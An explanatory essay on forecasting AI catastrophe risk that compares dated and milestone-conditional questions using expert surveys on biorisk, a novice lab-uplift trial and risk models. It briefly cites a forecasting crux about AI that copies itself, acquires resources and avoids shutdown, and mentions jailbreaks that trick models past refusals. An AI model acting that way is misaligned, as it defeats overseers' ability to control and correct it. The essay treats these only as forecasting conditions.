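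The ratio also does not measure how much a deliberate slowdown would improve safety, because slow progress is itself evidence that AI is hard to build.

The tournament's AI experts used the same definition of catastrophe in 2022, and their unconditional figures of 0.35%, 5% and 12% are close to the panel's figures for rapid progress. The panel's unconditional figure for 2100 would probably be between 2% and 10%. So the experts of 2026 look less worried than those of 2022, even though AI advanced quickly in between. This is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind, because the two groups had different members and the earlier one had only 30 people.

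Experts gave much higher probabilities when the threshold was much lower. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by the end of 2050. If it happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying by the 62% gives overall chances of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

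Those figures help make sense of another 2026 survey, which seems to contradict the panel. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over a fixed five-year period. On current trends, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, while the panel's highest figure for a catastrophe by 2030 was 1%. But a catastrophe in this survey could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026).

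The financial threshold matches the one in the panel's question about smaller events, so the 16% is the better comparison. The chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 10% if the 18 risks always occurred together, but would be at least 85% if they were independent. The two groups may therefore still disagree, though by far less than comparing 10% with 1% suggests.

### A share of votes or a probability?

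To combine the figures for slow and rapid progress into one dated probability, a reader needs to know how likely each scenario is. The panel seemed to give these probabilities in its first wave, in 2025, when the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030. The institute reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

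With those weights, the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be 3.8% if moderate progress were as safe as slow progress, and 7.8% if it were as dangerous as rapid progress. But the institute had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not for the probability of each scenario.

Critics pointed out in November 2025 that a share of votes is not a probability. An expert might answer 23% because she sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid", or because she is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway.

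Converting a vote share into a probability requires an assumption about how reliably the panel will vote. Suppose an expert expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 5% to choose it otherwise. An average expected share of 23% then implies a 21% chance of rapid progress. If she expects 80% and 15% instead, it implies a 12% chance. Few respondents probably did this arithmetic, and at least one later said he had misread the question.

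The critics also objected that a scenario could be the best match without coming true, so "rapid" would include worlds that fell well short of its description. They added that the slow scenario already assumed considerable progress, which may have led respondents to expect more than they otherwise would. A member of the institute's staff replied that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. In that scenario, people made nearly all real breakthroughs, and AI has since gone beyond that, at least in mathematics.

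The institute asked in this way so that it could score the question in 2030, when people might still disagree about whether progress had been rapid. Asking about the whole panel also stops a stubborn expert from being marked correct just because he says he was right. The Wave 8 question about AGI relies on the panel's judgement too, but it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, so its 80% is a probability.

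By early December the institute had corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Both now describe the 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The correction doesn't show what probabilities the experts would have given. If the chance of rapid progress were 12% instead of 23%, the lower estimate of catastrophe by 2100 would fall from 3.8% to 3.0%. For this estimate, the mistake therefore matters less than not knowing how dangerous moderate progress would be.

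One of the critics proposed asking each expert for their own probability of rapid progress and for a forecast of the panel's vote that the institute could score later. The institute could also replace the broad scenario with a specific, measurable ability, as it did in a separate survey of biosecurity experts.

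## Yearly risk once a capability has been reached

Some forecasters use a test score as the milestone because it is easier to check than whether AI progress has been "rapid". They then ask about harm in a single later year, which gives a yearly risk at a given level of capability. To turn this into a probability of harm by a calendar date, a reader needs to know when AI reaches that level and how the yearly risk changes afterwards.

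### Forecasts of an epidemic in 2028

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The respondents then gave new estimates under thirteen assumptions about what large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could do by early 2026.

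One assumption was that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix failed laboratory experiments. In another part of the survey, respondents assumed that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and estimated how much various safeguards would help.

| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
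| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers were similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes two sets of safeguards. Under the first, AI companies would keep their most advanced models from being downloaded and would block jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Under the second, major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. In these forecasts, the two sets together removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added to the risk.

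The order of the second and third rows is surprising. The median risk is slightly lower if half of all non-experts can make influenza virus than if AI does well on a test, though the former sounds more alarming. Respondents may have thought that AI as good as a top team would also help skilled attackers, or would be dangerous in ways unrelated to influenza. Or they may not have compared the two answers.

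More than three quarters of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. But only about 3% of the 1,500 experts invited completed the survey, which they had been told could take 5 to 15 hours. People who already worried about AI and biology may have been more willing to spend that long on it.

### Do the two forecasts fit together?

The 0.3% should be a weighted average over futures in which AI passes the virology test by early 2026 and futures in which it doesn't. If p is the probability of a pass by then, and r is the risk in 2028 without one, then

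0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r.

The risk r can't be negative, so p can be at most 0.3/1.5, or 20%. A forecaster who put a 40% chance on a pass by early 2026 would contradict herself, because those futures alone would contribute 0.6 percentage points of risk, twice her overall estimate of 0.3%.

The real limit is lower than 20% because r is not zero. A skilled attacker could cause an epidemic without AI, and AI might pass the test in 2027, too late for the condition but early enough to raise the risk in 2028. If r is 0.2%, p is about 8%, and if r is about 0.24%, p is 5%. Most respondents did not expect AI to match the best team until after 2030, so we would expect their p to be small, and the medians are consistent with each other.

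But medians can mislead, as they can with the panel's dates for AGI. They can pass a consistency check that some respondents fail, and they can also fail it when every respondent's answers are consistent. The invented example below has the same two medians as the survey.

| | Risk in 2028 | Risk given a pass | Highest possible chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.1% | 1.5% | 7% |
| Expert B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 75% |
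| Expert C | 2% | 3% | 67% |
| **Median** | **0.3%** | **1.5%** | **67%** |

Dividing the medians gives a limit of 20%, although two of the three experts could think a pass is more likely than not without contradicting themselves. To check a survey properly, an analyst has to divide each respondent's figures and compare the result with that respondent's forecast of when AI will pass.

The same calculation works for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecasts of catastrophe under slow and rapid progress. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall estimate of the risk as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The chance of rapid progress can therefore be at most about 24% based on the 2030 figures and 25% based on the 2050 figures.

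### What happened after AI passed the test

The respondents gave their forecasts between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. Williams and colleagues then ran a follow-up study with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and found that, as of April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model matched the best team. The condition had come true a year before its deadline and more than five years before the median respondent expected.

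TIME reported the study under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The 0.3% and the 1.5% are both forecasts for 2028, so the factor of five compares two possible versions of that year. The article, however, compared the danger with that of a year earlier.

The headline also assumes that the experts' overall forecast should rise to 1.5% now that AI has passed. That would be right if they had thought through what the condition meant and had learned nothing else since. An expert who doesn't adopt their earlier conditional forecast has either learned something more or changed their mind about what the condition means.

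One reason to change their mind is that the early pass is evidence about the test. Suppose a respondent thinks the test is equally likely to be a good or a poor guide to danger. The risk after a pass is 2.7% if the test is a good guide and stays at 0.3% if it is a poor one, which averages to 1.5%. But a test that required practical skill would be harder for AI to pass so soon. If the chance of a pass by early 2026 is 5% for a good guide and 20% for a poor one, then a pass lowers the chance that the test is a good guide from 50% to 20%, and the risk is about 0.8%.

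A careful respondent would have given 0.8% in the survey, because the question already specified a pass by early 2026. Someone who overlooked this and gave 1.5% would have a good reason to lower that figure once o3 had passed.

One could also argue for a figure above 1.5%. AI that matched top virologists in April 2025 has almost three years to improve before 2028, whereas respondents had to imagine AI reaching that level in early 2026, which leaves about two. On this view, respondents mainly underestimated how fast AI was improving, and AI in 2028 will be more capable than they pictured.

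### What a high score means in a laboratory

The main argument for discounting the test is that answering questions is different from doing experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a new model's results on the test, describes the test as a measure of "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". The questions are hard even for experts, who scored only 21.1% on the 107 that need no images. METR (2026) notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, but that it was unclear how much a novice could do with its help.

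Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that stood in for making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The participants received no written protocols and no training in the techniques.

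Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without it, so the difference means little. The AI group did better on most of the individual tasks and usually got further through the steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

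So o3 outscored most virologists on a written test, but models of its generation made little difference to beginners in the lab. This is good evidence that the test score does not directly measure danger. It is weaker evidence about the risk in 2028, because the models in the trial are now more than a year old, and eight weeks may be too little time to finish the work, even for someone who keeps making progress with AI's help.

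The result is also weak evidence about work that people can do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI let people with limited training in biology perform such tasks at or above the level of experts. An attacker needs both kinds of skill, and AI may remove one barrier long before the other.

### A second survey, and a third

The Forecasting Research Institute did not publish new answers from the original respondents, but it surveyed another group after the o3 result. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome of the laboratory trial. They also asked for estimates of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage.

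The median risk was 0.3%, the same as before AI passed the test. The definition had become slightly broader, which should, if anything, have raised the figure. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's outcome. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

This suggests that forecasters did not treat the test result as a reason to multiply the risk by five. It isn't proof, because the second group contained different people who might never have given 1.5%, and nobody asked them about the virology test. The match between the two medians of 0.3% could also easily be luck, since the middle half of the first set of answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

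The forecasters had expected AI to help much more in the trial than it did. Their median predictions were 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, with 8% and 16%. If the respondents of early 2025 had similar expectations, part of their 1.5% may have come from assuming that AI with knowledge of virology would also be good at teaching laboratory work.

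Parry and colleagues then asked how the risk in 2028 would change if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. Experts in the first survey gave a similar figure, 1.25%, if half of non-experts could make influenza virus. Forecasters therefore still seem to think that AI could make an epidemic several times more likely, but they want evidence that it helps people in a laboratory before raising their forecasts that far.

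They didn't expect to see this soon. Their median prediction for the success rate with AI was 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would rise before, and these predictions could be too low for the same reason.

AI changes quickly, so a survey every year or so is a slow way to follow it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard launched in September 2026, collects weekly forecasts of catastrophic risks, including biological ones, from AI models. It also collects forecasts that assume faster or slower progress in AI. The models can answer the same questions before and after a result such as o3's, which would show whether their forecasts moved to the values they had given conditional on that result.

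### From a yearly risk to a risk by a date

If the yearly risk of an epidemic is a constant h, the chance of at least one within n years is 1 − (1 − h)^n. If the risk changes when AI reaches a certain level, the chance of avoiding an epidemic throughout the period is still the product of the chances of avoiding one in each year. With a yearly risk of 0.3% before the capability is reached and 1.5% afterward, the ten-year risk is as follows.

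| AI reaches the capability | Risk within ten years |
|---|---|
| Never | 3.0% |
| After five years | 8.7% |
| At the start | 14.0% |

The middle figure is 1 − 0.997^5 × 0.985^5. If the capability is equally likely to arrive at the start of any of the ten years, the average risk is 9.2%. A full probability distribution over arrival dates can replace these equal chances.

Safeguards change the cumulative risk in the same way. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts' estimate of 1.25% a year without safeguards would add up to 11.8% over ten years. Their estimate of 0.4% a year with safeguards would add up to 3.9%. If governments and companies took two years to introduce the safeguards, the ten-year total would be 5.6%. Each year of delay adds a little under one percentage point.

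All these figures assume that the yearly risk stays constant except when the capability or the safeguards arrive. The survey gives little support for this assumption because it asked only about 2028. If AI matched top virologists by early 2026, much better AI would probably exist two years later, so the 1.5% includes some of the danger from later models. It may therefore be too high for the first year after AI matches top virologists and too low for the tenth, though better vaccines or surveillance could lower the risk in later years.

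Compounding a single yearly figure also overstates the ten-year risk if the forecaster is unsure what the yearly risk is. If her 1.5% averages over an even chance of 0% and 3%, the ten-year risk is 13.1% instead of 14.0%. If it averages over a 10% chance that the risk is 15% a year and a 90% chance that it is zero, the ten-year risk is only 8.0%. An epidemic will probably happen within the decade if the yearly risk is 15%, so later years can add little to a total that cannot exceed 10%.

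In that example, every quiet year makes the dangerous case less likely. After ten quiet years, its probability falls from 10% to about 2%, and the risk for the next year falls from 1.5% to about 0.3%. A forecaster who expects to learn from quiet years should therefore not use the same yearly risk for all ten years.

### Calculating the yearly risk from its parts

The survey respondents went straight from a test result to a yearly risk, and it is hard to tell which part of their reasoning a new piece of evidence should change. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, builds the yearly risk from six quantities:

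1. the number of people with a given level of training
2. the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
3. the share who would be caught or stopped
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the share of attacks that would grow into an epidemic
6. the number of deaths if one did

The model covers only "lone wolves", meaning up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic counts if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti estimated the quantities from past attacks, comparable events in other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey, and used simulations to combine the uncertainties.

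The model's milestone is reached when a randomised trial finds that AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts judges that AI can help produce a satisfactory attack plan. If nobody adds safeguards, reaching it raises the yearly risk from 0.15% (90% range 0.02 to 1.4%) to about 1% (0.15 to 13%). Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave lower medians of 0.1% before the milestone and 0.6% after.

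The number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold. This is because most of the newly capable people have no doctorate in laboratory biology, and Righetti assumes that people without one are much less likely to attempt an attack. The estimate keeps these quantities separate, so a reader who disagrees with this assumption can change it and keep the rest.

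Righetti's increase from 0.15% to 1% is similar to the survey's increase from 0.3% to 1.5%, but the agreement is not independent evidence, because he co-wrote the survey study, was a senior author of the laboratory trial, and used a model that draws partly on survey data. The estimates also cover different events. The survey's question was not limited to lone wolves, which is one reason to expect its figures to be higher.

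The model handles the o3 result better than the survey did, because its laboratory milestone requires AI to help people do the work, not only answer questions about it. The AI models of mid-2025 had probably not reached that milestone. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the upper end of a rough 95% interval for the gain from AI was about seven percentage points, although the tasks were only a stand-in for making influenza virus and most participants had not yet graduated. A reader would keep the yearly risk from lone wolves near 0.15% until a newer trial found a larger gain.

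But such trials are slow and expensive, whereas a company can run a test on every new model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method that can use both kinds of evidence. SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risk, developed the method and has applied it mainly to cyberattacks.

An analyst first picks representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method. For each scenario, the analyst estimates the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage, assuming the attackers make little or no use of AI. The analyst then chooses indicators of AI's abilities, such as test scores, and asks experts how each quantity would change at different values of the indicators. Finally, a simulation combines the ranges the experts give into a distribution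 of yearly damage.

In a hypothetical case, experts estimate that attackers succeed at one stage 10% of the time without AI, 15% of the time with a model that scores 40 on some test, and 30% of the time with one that scores 60. If nothing else changes, expected damage is 1.5 times the baseline at a score of 40 and three times the baseline at 60. If the model that scores 60 also doubles the success rate at another stage, expected damage is six times the baseline. Murray and colleagues cite such combinations as a reason to model the whole attack, because two abilities can be dangerous together even when neither is worrying alone.

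Righetti compares the risk on either side of a threshold, while Murray and colleagues aim to estimate the risk at every score. Their approach is easier to combine with a forecast of AI progress, because a forecaster who expects a score of 40 next year and 60 the year after can look up the expected damage for both. It also depends more on the link between scores and real attacks. If the experts who estimate that link exaggerate what a high score means, as the biosecurity respondents may have done, every later estimate will contain the same error until someone asks them again.

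Cyberattacks are common enough for such a mistake to show up in the data. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly totals hardly change, its makers will know to revise it. The absence of large biological attacks puts an upper limit on the baseline risk, but it is too little evidence to choose between Righetti's two figures. The chance of twenty years without a lone-wolf epidemic is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.15% and 82% if it is 1%.

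## Arguments for dated questions and for milestone questions

A question about an AI catastrophe by 2040 will have an answer by then, while a question about a catastrophe after AGI may stay open for decades, and will never be answered if AGI never comes. But a dated forecast combines how fast the forecaster expects AI to improve with how dangerous they think it is, so two people can give the same number for opposite reasons. Which question is better depends on whether someone wants to score forecasters, compare risks, understand a disagreement or write a rule.

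### The case for a date

The simplest argument for dated questions is that the date always arrives, so someone can check the forecasts and find out who forecasts well. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues point out in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that most evidence about forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that close within two years. In one comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days.

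Forecasts of AI catastrophe are much harder to score. Most people who answer a question about 2100 will die before it resolves. A question about 2030 will resolve soon, but the absence of a catastrophe by then would be little evidence of who forecast better. If one forecaster gives a 1% chance of catastrophe and another gives 0.1%, they give 99% and 99.9% chances of no catastrophe, so that outcome favours the second forecaster by a factor of only about 1.01.

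Extinction forecasts are also hard to reward properly, because nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened. Forecasters can collect a reward only if people survive, and in that case the lowest forecast always scores best, so someone who cared only about the reward would answer 0% whatever they believed. Dated questions work better for smaller harms, such as the one in the panel question, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people.

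A common date also makes it possible to compare AI with other dangers. For example, a government can compare the chances of an AI catastrophe, a nuclear war and a severe pandemic by 2050. But which danger is more likely can depend on the date chosen. The table compares the AI risk from the earlier worked example, which has a median of ten years to the milestone and a 20% eventual risk, with a hypothetical danger that has a constant 0.2% chance of happening each year.

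| Within | AI catastrophe | Steady danger |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.25% | 0.40% |
| 10 years | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 25 years | 12.2% | 4.9% |

With a two-year deadline, AI looks like the smaller problem, and an official might reasonably ignore a risk of a quarter of one percent. Over 25 years, the AI risk is two and a half times as large as the other danger. The short deadline leaves out most of the AI risk because the milestone will probably not have been reached by then. Asking about several dates largely solves this, as long as people don't quote only the forecast for the nearest one.

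The third argument for dated questions is that they help with planning. Governments and charities budget by the year, and laws, treaties and power stations take years to complete. Planners can use a dated probability to see how much of the risk falls within the period they are planning for. But a plan tied to a year will be badly timed if AI progresses faster or slower than expected.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed people about early signs of extinction risk from AI. They had planned to ask everyone about 2030, 2050 and 2070, but those years turned out to be a poor choice for people who expected fast progress, so the interviewers let participants propose their own.

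### The year with a 10% chance of AGI

Most forecasters summarise their timelines with a median, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not. In *AI Risk timelines*, Colbourn (2026) argues that the headline should instead be the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving. Colbourn wants a global treaty banning superintelligent AI, and it would have to be in force before AGI arrives. If the median were treated as the deadline, the treaty would have an even chance of being too late.

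Writing in January, Colbourn put the 10% date in 2026 itself. He based this on a forecast whose 80% interval began in 2027, which leaves roughly a 10% chance of an earlier date. He accepted that other forecasts pointed to 2027, but thought this was only slightly less urgent. He also borrowed the computer scientist Stuart Russell's analogy that if astronomers saw a 10% chance of aliens landing this year, people would be doing far more than they are about AI.

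The argument is sound for any disaster that people have to prevent in advance. It also helps that forecasters sometimes agree more about early dates than late ones. In August, the dates by which Halstead and Lifland each gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving were five months apart. Their median dates were a year apart, and their 90% dates were more than twenty years apart.

But the argument doesn't justify 10% in particular. The right level depends on how burdensome the precaution is and how dangerous AGI would be. If AGI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, a 10% chance of AGI this year means a 2% chance of building AGI this year that leads to catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk given AGI at 2% would get the same figure only if AGI were certain to arrive this year. Colbourn's headline therefore needs to be paired with a probability of catastrophe given the AGI milestone. Marcus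 Abramovitch, who commented on the post, put both the chance of AGI in 2026 and the chance of doom given AGI at 10% or less, which implies at most a 1% chance of AGI arriving in 2026 and leading to doom. He still thought AI risk was among the most important things to work on.

Audiences can also tire of warnings based on a 10% date. If AGI has a constant hazard of about 10% a year, the 10% date is always one year away. A campaigner who announced it every January would have a 59% chance of seeing five years pass without AGI. As of early December 2026, the AGI that Colbourn warned about has not arrived, but this is hardly evidence against a 10% forecast, since an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

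### The case for a milestone

Supporters of milestone questions say they separate disagreement about timing from disagreement about danger, and that their answers stay current longer. During 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder moved about two years closer. A shift like that changes every dated forecast for the next decade, but it changes the risk given the milestone only to the extent that an early arrival is more or less dangerous than a late one.

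Milestones also suit rules that should apply only when AI can do certain things. A requirement to protect a model from theft "once it can help a novice make a virus" doesn't need a date, because it is appropriate whether that happens in 2027 or 2040.

The main objection to milestone questions is that milestones are vague. A commenter called fergusq raised this about the Metaculus question on weak AGI, which Colbourn's argument relied on. To count as weak AGI, a single system has to pass a version of the Turing test, do well on a test of ambiguous sentences, reach the 75th percentile on an old mathematics exam for school students, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play. Apart from the Turing test, these are narrow tasks, and passing them does not make a system dangerous.

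Colbourn replied that one unified system had to do all four tasks, so it would have to be general. But fergusq pointed out that a company could train one neural network on those tasks without making it good at anything else. Colbourn accepted this, though he noted that nobody seemed to have done it.

A more precise milestone may still miss what people care about. Another Metaculus question is about when AI could build a programming system that can itself write speech-recognition software from scratch. Some people in its comment section argue that AI can already do this by following standard recipes. The question's background text is about an AI that can improve on its own design, but the conditions don't require this.

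Colbourn suggested that the most relevant test would be whether AI can do research as well as the best staff at AI companies. But he warned that by the time anyone could confirm that a system had passed, it might be too late to prevent a catastrophe. In reply, fergusq advised forecasting automated AI research directly, or a good indicator of it. A useful indicator has to come early enough to leave time to act, so it will usually be an indirect measure of the danger.

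### When the condition never comes true

Forecasting platforms normally cancel a conditional question if its condition fails. This does not reward dishonesty. Suppose a platform gives a penalty of (q − x)², where q is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is p but reports q adds (q − p)² to their expected penalty. If the penalty applies only when condition C comes true, the expected cost of misreporting is

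P(C) × (q − p)².

Forecasters still get the best expected score on a conditional question by reporting their honest probability, but they have less incentive to work it out carefully when the condition is unlikely. Reporting 10% when the true probability is 30% adds 0.04 to the expected Brier penalty if the condition is certain to be met, but only 0.0008 if it has a 2% chance. Few people will spend a week on a question to avoid such a small penalty.

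A platform could avoid cancelling questions by asking two dated ones, whether AGI will arrive by 2040 and whether AGI will arrive by 2040 *and* cause a catastrophe by 2050. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the risk of a catastrophe by 2050 given AGI by 2040. But suppose two forecasters both give AGI by 2040 a 50% chance, and one puts the risk of catastrophe given AGI at 20% while the other puts it at 2%. They answer the second question with 10% and 1%. If AGI does not arrive by 2040, their penalties on that question are 0.01 and 0.0001, so the forecaster who thought AGI was safer gets the better score, although nobody has learned anything about its safety.

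The conditional forecasts that people can score first are also not typical, because they come from futures in which the milestone arrived early. A forecaster might expect a 40% risk from early AGI and a 20% risk from late AGI, and give 30% overall. If AGI does arrive early, 30% will look too low, even though it was a correct average when the forecaster gave it.

Milestones that will probably be reached soon avoid much of this. AI has already passed the virology test in the 2025 biosecurity survey, so at the start of 2029 analysts can score the experts' forecast that, given a pass, the chance of an epidemic in 2028 would be 1.5%. One year without an epidemic would not show whether 1.5% was right, but analysts could pool this forecast with many others whose conditions were met.

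### Timing or danger?

If people disagree about AI risk only because they expect AGI at different times, they should agree once they all assume that it has arrived. Rosenberg and colleagues collected data that can test this. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

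The participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The two sides' initial medians were 25% and 0.1%. They then looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their forecasts. For each crux, they estimated how likely a "yes" was and how high the risk would be if the answer was yes.

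| Condition | Chance: worried | Chance: sceptics | Risk given it: worried | Risk given it: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 25% | 0.1% |
| AI creates and deploys new AI software by itself by 2030 | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.21% |
| Computing needed for a top result falls a hundredfold within a month by 2030 | 15% | 2% | 32% | 0.3% |
| Evaluators find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
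| World output grows by over 15% in a year by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 26% | 0.5% |

The groups disagreed a lot about whether these events would happen, but most of the gap between their risk estimates remained when they assumed the events had happened. Even if AI were writing and deploying AI by 2030, the worried group's estimate would be over 140 times the sceptics'. Assuming the evaluators' finding brings the estimates closest as a ratio, from 250:1 to 25:1, but the gap in percentage points only falls from 24.9 to 24.

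The two groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely this century. The worried group gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. If a catastrophe requires such AI, dividing each group's final forecast of catastrophe (20% and 0.12%) by these figures gives the chance of catastrophe once powerful AI exists, about 23% for the worried group and 0.13% for the sceptics. The milestone questions therefore worked as their supporters promise, showing that the dispute was mostly about what happens after powerful AI arrives.

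Even given the milestone, the two groups' disagreement is partly about timing, not only about danger. When forecasting the year AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future, the worried group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. Some sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that only people could do, slow progress in robotics, or a decision not to use powerful AI widely. If they are right, few catastrophes could happen by 2100 even if AI eventually becomes very dangerous.

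This explanation fits forecasts for a broader set of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human wellbeing.

| At least one of these harms | Worried | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |

The worried group put nearly all its risk in this century, while the sceptics put most of theirs later. The sceptics' medians add up to more than the 30% they gave for the whole thousand years, which is possible because separate medians need not sum to the median of the total. Forecasts for the year 3000 deserve little trust, but they suggest that "the risk given AGI by 2100" still depends a good deal on when forecasters expect the harm. Removing that dependence would require asking for the risk given that AI has displaced humans, with no deadline for the harm, which Rosenberg and colleagues did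 not do.

Vague wording in a condition can also mislead. If the condition is only that AI "resists shutdown", a worried person may picture an AI defying a government, while a sceptic pictures a harmless laboratory test that technically counts. Their estimates of the conditional risk then differ partly because they are imagining different events.

### How much an answer by 2030 would help

Identifying the source of a disagreement does not necessarily resolve it. Rosenberg and colleagues paired each worried participant with each sceptic and calculated how much each crux would narrow the gap between them, averaged over its possible answers. The most effective crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would find the dangerous abilities in the third condition above. It would close about 5% of the gap for the median pair.

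They called this sceptic Blake and the worried participant Yael.

| | Chance of "yes" | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" | Risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% | 0.20% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% | 22.9% |

A "yes" would widen their gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 30, and a "no" would narrow it to about 19. Their combined odds of a "yes" are 22%, so the expected gap is 21.7 points, one point less than today. This is a 4.6% reduction, or 5.35% on the logarithmic scale Rosenberg and colleagues used to measure disagreement.

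The question helps mainly because the worried side would lower its risk estimates if nothing alarming happened by 2030. The sceptics can't be expected to change their estimates much in either direction. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because their present estimate would then have to be higher than 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute also notes that if a single question could be expected to settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

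Events during the project changed forecasts more than the best crux would. The worried group's median fell by five points in two months. Six members lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited government and public responses to AI after the release of GPT-4.

Some milestones have little effect on forecasts of AI risk because they don't bear on what people fear. The 2023 participants gave low odds that AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030, with medians of 10% for the worried group and 20% for the sceptics. AI has since solved many problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. But neither group had expected such a success to change its mind much. The worried group's risk estimate was 20% with a success and about 24% without one, and the sceptics' estimate was 0.12% with one and 0.10% without.

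### What makes a question informative

McCaslin and colleagues looked for better questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each participant described events that would change their estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions and compared 13 of them with the ten most popular suitable AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

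McCaslin and colleagues used forecasts from eight superforecasters to calculate, for each question, what share of a person's uncertainty about extinction the answer would remove on average. The uncertainty of a probability p is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For example, someone might put the risk at 20% and the chance of an event at 35%. If their estimate of the risk would rise to 28% if the event happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't, learning the answer would remove about 2% of their uncertainty.

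| Question | Origin | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems deprive many people of assets, votes or other basic freedoms? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Does an effort to align superhuman AI succeed? | Platforms | 0.28% |
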